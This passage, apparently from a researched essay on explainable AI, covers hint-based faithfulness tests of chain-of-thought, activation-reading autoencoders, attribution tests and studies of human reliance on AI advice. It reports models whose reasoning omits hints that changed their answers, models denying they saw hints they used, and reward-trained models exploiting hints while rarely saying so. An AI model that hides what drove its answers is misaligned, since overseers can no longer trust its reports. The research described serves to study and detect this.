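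A language model can also summarise another model's feature attributions. For the applicant who scored 20, it might receive Shapley values of −27.5, −27.5 and −15 and write that the score was low mainly because of the missing experience and skills test. If it added that employers value steady work, that reason would come from the language model, not the screening table.

| Text | Connection to the calculation | Main weakness |
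|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | The model uses it as input for the answer | The answer may not depend on it |
| Justification after the answer | None guaranteed | It may be a plausible invention |
| Summary of attributions | Depends on the attribution method | The summary may add or lose information |

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't observe why a model gave an answer, but they can supply a reason. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

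In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the answers' positions or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. In another experiment, models trained with rewards for correct answers learned to exploit hints, but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

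Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers had published the trained networks, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

| What the prompt said | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
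|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A hidden label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, possibly because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judging was more generous. Young also judged the same cases in two ways. One method accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. The other had a language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave 97.3%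 and the second 53.9%. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often written reasoning is faithful in general.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, but short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap alone does not show suppression. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

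The test can also count a random change of answer as an effect of the hint. A model that switches at random among four options will pick the hinted one a third of the time. Young used settings meant to make answers repeatable, but *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations to identical questions, and recommends against relying on single runs.

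### When a model needs its written steps

A chain of thought can be informative even if it leaves out a hint. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before it writes the next token. To solve a longer problem, it has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. For example, a model may be able to add two numbers without written steps but need them for a long dosage calculation. A mistake in one step could change the final dose, and a doctor who read the steps could find the mistake.

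Following a professor's suggestion takes hardly any calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The hint test therefore mostly covers influences that are easy to leave out. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues defended written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider one option first and then work through a real argument for it. The argument would be part of the calculation, although a reader would not learn what prompted it.

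Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. If the model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that half. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

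The argument from necessity also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when the written steps are necessary, they may not mean what they appear to mean, because models can encode information in ordinary-looking text, as a rationale generator can encode it in the words it selects.

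A developer can ensure that the answer depends on the stated steps by having the language model write them as a short program, which a computer runs and anyone can inspect. Young notes that this works for structured problems but not for open-ended reasoning. It also doesn't explain how the model turned the problem into a program, so the program may use a false fact. A scorecard that relies on a language model to read CVs has the same weakness.

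### Predicting the answers to altered questions

The hint test checks for one omission. A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability and measures how many new cases an explanation lets people predict (generality) and how often those predictions are right (precision).

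Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement with

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means people predict every decision correctly when given the explanation, and a negative value means the explanation misleads them. Suppose someone knows only that the screening table rejected the applicant with no favourable features, and has to predict its decisions on the other seven types of applicant. Without an explanation, they might predict rejection every time and be right for five of the seven.

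| Explanation of the rejection | Correct predictions out of 7 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| "The applicant has no experience" | 5 | 0 |
| "The applicant has an employment gap" | 3 | −1 |
| "Applicants need both experience and the skills test" | 7 | 1 |

This assumes that people take each explanation literally and expect an applicant to pass once the stated problem is gone. The statement about experience is true, but it doesn't help because it corrects two predictions and makes two others wrong.

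Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In most of the tasks, a model read a short description and made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other language models predicted its judgement on a case that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved prediction for every model, by 11% to 37% on the formula above. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

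But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice, and only the second case showed that the model did not follow it consistently.

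Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare reasoning, justifications and summaries. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a fourth predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
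|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |

A plain template was much more useful than fluent rewording, probably because the rewording omitted some of the quoted sentence. A company that already has attributions may therefore gain little by having a language model reword them.

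Reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit may have come from information about the passage. One model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting that model's answers, and by 18.2 points on average in predicting the other two models' answers. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's answers without revealing much about how that particular model works. In both studies, language models made the predictions, so the results do not show how much the explanations would help people.

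### Whether models know their own reasons

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable. They take this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that outsiders can't get.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other model did. This result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' if a model has some information about its own behaviour that an outsider can learn from enough examples, because Mayne and colleagues' external models had no such training.

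Karvonen and colleagues built their training data from behaviour that nobody had planned. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 read a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here random is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the misleading names were evidently the main cause. An investigation with several such experiments cost about $1–2.

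### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasons are unreliable, researchers can instead try to read its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to do this. The first writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction.

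They measure success by

1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activations

The systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. This measure doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude. It also doesn't require the description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares lists of numbers, not claims. The two models could in principle develop a code, as with a rationale generator.

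Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code hidden in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. They then compared the descriptions with the text the model had been processing. Many specific claims were false, such as one naming a Korean king who did not appear in the text. Claims about the text's general subject were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens.

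This comparison can't check a claim about what the model was planning, because the plan isn't in the text. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". To test this, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. With a large enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, but it showed that the description had captured something that affected the output.

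The translations can also reveal what an answer leaves out. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's different result. The translations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account.

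The translator is itself a language model and may add its own inferences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that some explanations reflect the translating model's processing, not that of the model under study. For example, a translator that detects a medical record might infer that doctors would often consider pneumonia, and write that the model is considering it.

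Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained the model that translates activations into text to make fewer false claims by briefly rewarding it for true ones. Rewarding it for too long made its descriptions vague. They also set tests based on practical investigations. In one, a model answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and the description of its activations had to show whether the hint caused the error. Performance on this test did not improve after early training or with any of their changes to the method. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

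Karvonen and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave an AI agent three tools for reading activations. The tools were a natural language autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features, and an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations, of the kind described in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Compared with just reading the conversation, none of them helped the agent predict whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

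The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find secrets that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such a secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. The cause of everyday behaviour, however, is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", and the difficulty is working out which detail mattered.

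Anthropic already uses these translations to help audit its models before release. Lindsey writes that the need for tools that inspect activations has become more urgent, because more of a model's reasoning may happen without appearing in its text. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the translations, and suggest using the translations to form hypotheses that other methods can check. Producing the translations takes a lot of computation, because each description runs to about 500 tokens and covers the activations at only one token of the original text.

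### Asking a chatbot why

When a doctor or recruiter asks a chatbot why it gave its advice, the chatbot writes a justification after the answer. The justification can still be useful. If the chatbot cites a patient's weight loss as the reason for a scan, the doctor can check the record and decide whether weight loss justifies one, even if it played no part in the chatbot's calculation. But the Court of Justice requires explanations of automated decisions to describe the procedure "actually applied", and an employer who copied a chatbot's justification into a rejection letter could not be confident that it did.

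If a chatbot rejects a CV and gives the employment gap as the reason, the recruiter can test this explanation by submitting the CV several times with the gap and several times without it, keeping everything else the same. If the recommendation stays the same, the gap did not decide the result by itself. It may still matter in combination with something else, just as experience matters in the screening table only when the applicant also has the skills test.

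Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because the chatbot's earlier answer could act as a hint. The user's own opinion can also act as a hint. A doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" should ask again without the suggestion before treating the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion.

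## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Researchers test whether an explanation is true to the model by changing the input or the model and recording what happens to the prediction or the explanation. A recruiter can check a chatbot's stated reason in much the same way, by resubmitting a CV with one detail changed. These tests are needed because an explanation can't be verified just by looking at it. If a heat map for a photograph labelled "bird" highlights the branch under the bird, the classifier may have relied on the branch, or it may have relied on the bird and the explanation method may have failed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but researchers have not agreed on which to use.

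### Replacing the highest-ranked features

A deletion test checks how an explanation ranks the features. The tester replaces the top feature with its value in a reference case, runs the model again, then replaces the next feature as well, and so on. With a photograph, the tester might fill small squares with random pixels. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change quickly.

For the applicant who scored 20, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood puts the employment gap (G) first. Shapley values put experience (E) and the skills test (T) first if the reference case has all three favourable features. Replacing a feature here means giving the applicant what they lack:

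| Features restored | Order G, E, T | Order E, T, G |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 30 |
| Two | 45 | 80 |
| Three | 90 | 90 |

The order G, E, T does better than E, T, G after one change and worse after two. A common measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the change in score over several steps, counting the original case as a change of zero. Over the whole table, G, E, T averages 28.75 points and E, T, G averages 35. If the tester stops after one change, G, E, T averages 10 and E, T, G averages 5, so the order that scores higher still depends on when the tester stops.

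The tester can also start from the reference case and give it the applicant's values for only the top features. If those features explain the low score, the result should be close to 20. Changing only G gives 80 and changing only E gives 45, so the ranking E, T, G does better with one feature. Changing G and E gives 30 and changing E and T gives 40, so the ranking G, E, T does better with two. These results are the reverse of the deletion test's because experience and the skills test add little to the score separately but a lot together.

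Deleting parts of an image or text also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier's confidence may drop on a photograph with squares blanked out because the photograph looks unusual, regardless of which squares the tester chose. Hooker and colleagues' Remove and Retrain test avoids this by retraining the model without the features ranked most important. But the retrained model may rely on different features from the original, and outsiders usually cannot retrain a company's model.

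### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three well-known measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. If R is the set of top-ranked features, the measures are:

- comprehensiveness = score − score without R (higher is better)
- sufficiency = score − score with only R (lower is better)
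- infidelity = average of (change predicted by the attributions − actual change)² (lower is better)

They constructed a model with four yes-or-no features that gives a certain case a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations, using the top two features as R:

| Attributions | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
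|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The attributions in the top row exactly match the effect of removing each feature alone, but rank last on the other two measures.

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures and argue that most of the disagreement among them is not measurement error. Researchers agree that a faithful explanation represents the model accurately, but a list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Whoever runs the test has to choose the meaning that suits the explanation's use and justify that choice.

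They illustrate this with the reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named. If the lender had recorded that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

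Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two faults is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing one, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a general rule for this situation, but they do think the reference case should be close to the standard for approval, because the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short.

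### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes completely. If someone shuffled the eight scores in the screening table among its rows, a method that gave each applicant the same reasons as before could not be using the scores.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. They replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the pixels highlighted at each stage with those highlighted originally.

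| Method | What it shows | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Regions that matter to the last image-processing layer | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values set to zero at each layer | Stayed the same |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Stayed the same |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a reference image | Signs changed, but the picture looked similar |

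Integrated gradients show why people should not judge the result by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero almost immediately when the rankings reflected whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. The method multiplies gradients by pixel differences, so shapes in the photograph show through even when the gradients are meaningless. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

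In a related test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Gradients and GradCAM gave noticeably different explanations for this network and for one trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

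Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a method that turned the network's numbers into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass. Failing them is stronger evidence that a method is unfaithful, but the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained separate networks to identify different ones, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation then passed, highlighting the object that determined the label. If a photograph contains only a bird, the explanations for two very different networks may both highlight the bird because there is little else to highlight. Developers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling its model greatly changed the explanations.

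### Stability

A stability test changes the input slightly, in a way that should hardly affect the prediction, and measures how much the explanation changes. Large changes are suspicious, since two nearly identical borrowers with the same result would expect similar reasons. Explanations that change this easily can also be manipulated. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers deliberately altered the explanations of image classifiers.

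But an unstable explanation can be correct. In the screening table, the smallest possible change to an applicant is a change to one feature, such as passing the skills test. For the applicant with no favourable features, changing E, T or G alone is worth 10, 10 or 20 points respectively. For an applicant who has passed the skills test and has nothing else, the same changes are worth 50, 10 and 15. The most important feature changes from the employment gap to experience because the model treats the two applicants differently, so an explanation that gave everyone the same reasons would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

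Stability can conflict with useful advice. Suppose a lender's model gives its highest scores to loans of £10,000. A borrower asking for £9,900 would score higher by asking for slightly more, and one asking for £10,100 would score higher by asking for slightly less, so the advice has to reverse between two almost identical applications. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that Fokkema and colleagues proved that attributions that change smoothly can fail at such points.

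Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data with different random numbers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if features are correlated, no ranking of features can at once match every trained model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A single ranking that puts either feature above the other must be wrong about one of the models. The proof assumes that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues show is likely with common training methods. They also checked the proof by computer.

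Researchers found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie between features that the models use interchangeably. The average is a good description of what models trained on the same data tend to use. But a borrower rejected by one model needs an explanation of that model, which the average may describe poorly.

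### When explanation methods disagree

Comparing several methods is another way to look for problems when nobody knows the right answer. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations. The data scientists rarely compared the attribution values, because methods calculate these differently. They were more concerned when methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or showed the same feature pushing the prediction in opposite directions. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

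Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

number of features in both top-k lists / k

A comparison of LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods included a neural network trained on seven features of defendants scored by COMPAS. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a network that sorted news articles by topic, where for most pairs fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.

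The results for photographs depended on the size of the pieces being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants did not know or used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method. This is a poor way to choose the reasons for rejecting someone. Still, disagreement does not always mean that a method has failed. For the rejected applicant in the screening table, narrow LIME and Shapley values share no top feature, yet both are correct for the comparison they make.

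*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would make an arbitrary choice of method matter less. Agreement would not prove the explanations correct, since gradients and LIME with a narrow neighborhood can agree closely while both miss the effect of a larger change to the input.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can get around the lack of a known answer by making the data themselves. For example, they can add artificial lesions to brain scans, train a network to classify the lesions, and measure how much of the explanation falls on them. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests and describes a controlled study in which explanation methods tended to highlight visually striking parts of images, even if those parts were irrelevant or had never appeared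 in training.

Tests on simple artificial data can show that a method is faulty, but not that it will work on real data, which no artificial dataset fully reproduces. The tester also has to make sure the network learned to use the lesions. If it relied on some other clue, a faithful explanation would highlight that clue and get a low score.

### Suppressor variables

The right answer can be in dispute even when researchers know everything about the data. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two features, X1 and X2, and an outcome Y. X2 is unrelated to Y, and X1 = Y − X2. The best model is X1 + X2, because adding X2 back leaves exactly Y:

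| Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | Prediction: X1 + X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

Someone who knows only that X2 is 3 cannot tell whether Y is 1 or −1, yet X2 has the same weight in the model as X1. Compared with a reference case in which both features are 0, the Shapley values in the top row are −2 for X1 and 3 for X2. X2 has the larger value even though it is uninformative, and X1, which is informative, appears to count against the prediction.

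X2 is a suppressor variable, like the bonus for an easy test in the earlier example of estimating skill. Haufe and colleagues think such variables are common in real data. For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a model could use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual.

Deletion tests do not reveal the problem, because setting X2 to 0 in the top row changes the prediction from 1 to −2, which makes X2 look important. Wilming and colleagues derived the same result for permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across cases and measures the drop in accuracy.

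Haufe and colleagues argue that this makes popular methods misleading for most of their intended uses. A doctor may compare the important features with medical knowledge, a scientist may look for new causes of a disease, and a hospital may look for something to treat. All three assume that an important feature is related to the outcome, but gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all mark unrelated features as important.

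The weights and curves of interpretable models can mislead readers. If a model predicts Y as X1 + X2, many readers would conclude that a high X2 is a sign of a high Y, but that may be wrong. A hiring model might even give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another feature, so an auditor could not conclude from that weight alone that the model favoured one sex.

As with the bonus, one can reply that the attribution correctly reports what the formula uses. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, and that developers may want this information. But they object that doctors and regulators also need to know why the model uses a feature, which depends on how the data arose and cannot be worked out from the model alone.

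Another method, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, X2 scores zero and X1 does not. These scores are right for someone who wants to know which features are related to the outcome, but they would do badly in a deletion test.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not answer a person's question. Suppose two models give 10 points to an applicant with no experience and 30 to one with five years. In the first model, the score rises by 4 points a year. In the second, it rises to 34 at four years and then falls by 4 points a year. If the reference case has no experience, both models attribute 20 points to five years of experience. The attribution therefore cannot show whether a sixth year would add 4 points, as in the first model, or subtract 4, as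 in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for attribution methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases (completeness). If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature must also get the attribution it would get alone (linearity). SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

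- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes being considered.
- The developer could have ended up with any of a wide variety of models, including ones that behave in a given way near the case and follow various straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Let p be the chance of being right that they can guarantee for every model in which it raises the score, and q the same for every model in which it lowers it. The theorem states that

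p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof works like the example with years of experience. Changing the model far from the case can produce any attribution without affecting how the model behaves near that case.

This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows more about the model can do better. If the model is linear, for instance, the attributions do reveal the direction. To test this in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because these questions are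 about small changes. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that giving one number to a whole group can work where a separate number for each feature fails. In the screening table, an explanation could treat experience and the skills test as one item and report that gaining both raises the score from 20 to 80.

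Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on enough altered cases to answer it. For a model with ten continuous features whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. A lender could easily do this with its own model, but a rejected borrower who can try only a few alternative inputs could not.

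## Testing whether an explanation helps people decide

Even an explanation that accurately describes how the model reached its prediction may not lead to a better decision. A recruiter could misread it, ignore it, or find it so convincing that they stop checking the model's advice. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to ask people to make decisions that have known right answers and count how many they get right.

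### The three groups an experiment needs

An experiment should compare people who decide alone, people who also see the model's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. Suppose recruiters predict which applicants will do well in a job. Those working alone are right 60% of the time, those with advice 75%, and those with advice and an explanation 76%. Without the advice-only group, researchers would see an improvement of 16 percentage points and might credit all of it to the explanation, even though the explanation added only one point to the 15 gained from advice alone.

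Average accuracy can also hide a change in how people use the advice. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

where a is how often the model is right. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the advice more often in general:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90% | 95% |
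| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time | 74% | 69% |

Overreliance is following a model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can increase overreliance and reduce underreliance by amounts that cancel out, so a researcher who measured only the accuracy of people's decisions would find no effect. The same explanation would make decisions worse if the model became less accurate, for example because a hospital began using it on a different group of patients.

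### Satisfaction, trust and understanding

Many studies measure whether people like an explanation, trust the system or understand it, but these measures don't show whether people make correct decisions. A satisfied user may have stopped looking for mistakes, and more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should produce the right amount of trust, since users who trust a system too much can miss its errors and those who trust it too little can ignore its correct recommendations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, they found that ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people decided.

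Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do. In one set of experiments, success at this did not predict good decisions, and the radiologists in DARPA's programme could predict an algorithm's answer better than they could identify a collapsed lung. Greater transparency can even make a model harder to understand, according to research cited in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024).

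People are also poor at judging how much they rely on an AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, selected by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when justifying their choices. Everyone received the agent's arguments, so the trial cannot show whether the arguments had more effect than a bare suggestion would have. But the results are a good reason to measure what people decide instead of asking them whether an explanation influenced them.

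### The average effect of adding an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. It compares people who saw AI advice with explanations to unaided people (4,589 participants) and to people who saw the advice alone (7,706 participants). Haag reports each effect as the difference between the groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual participants vary.

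| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation vs no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation vs advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would mean about eight more correct decisions in every hundred, and an effect of 0.09 between one and two more, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

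Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag checked the studies for faults that can bias results, such as not reporting how participants were assigned to groups or dropping some participants afterwards. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the interval includes zero, so the remaining evidence is compatible with no average benefit.

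Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. For instance, a counterfactual may help someone explore how a model works but slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

The results varied between studies by more than chance would produce, but much of this variation came from five outlying results. Removing them left the effect at 0.10 and most of the remaining results consistent with one another. The analysis covers only the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, so it does not show whether explanations saved time or changed the balance between overreliance and underreliance. Some groups that received advice without explanations also saw the model's confidence, which could have affected the comparison.

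### Learning from outcomes

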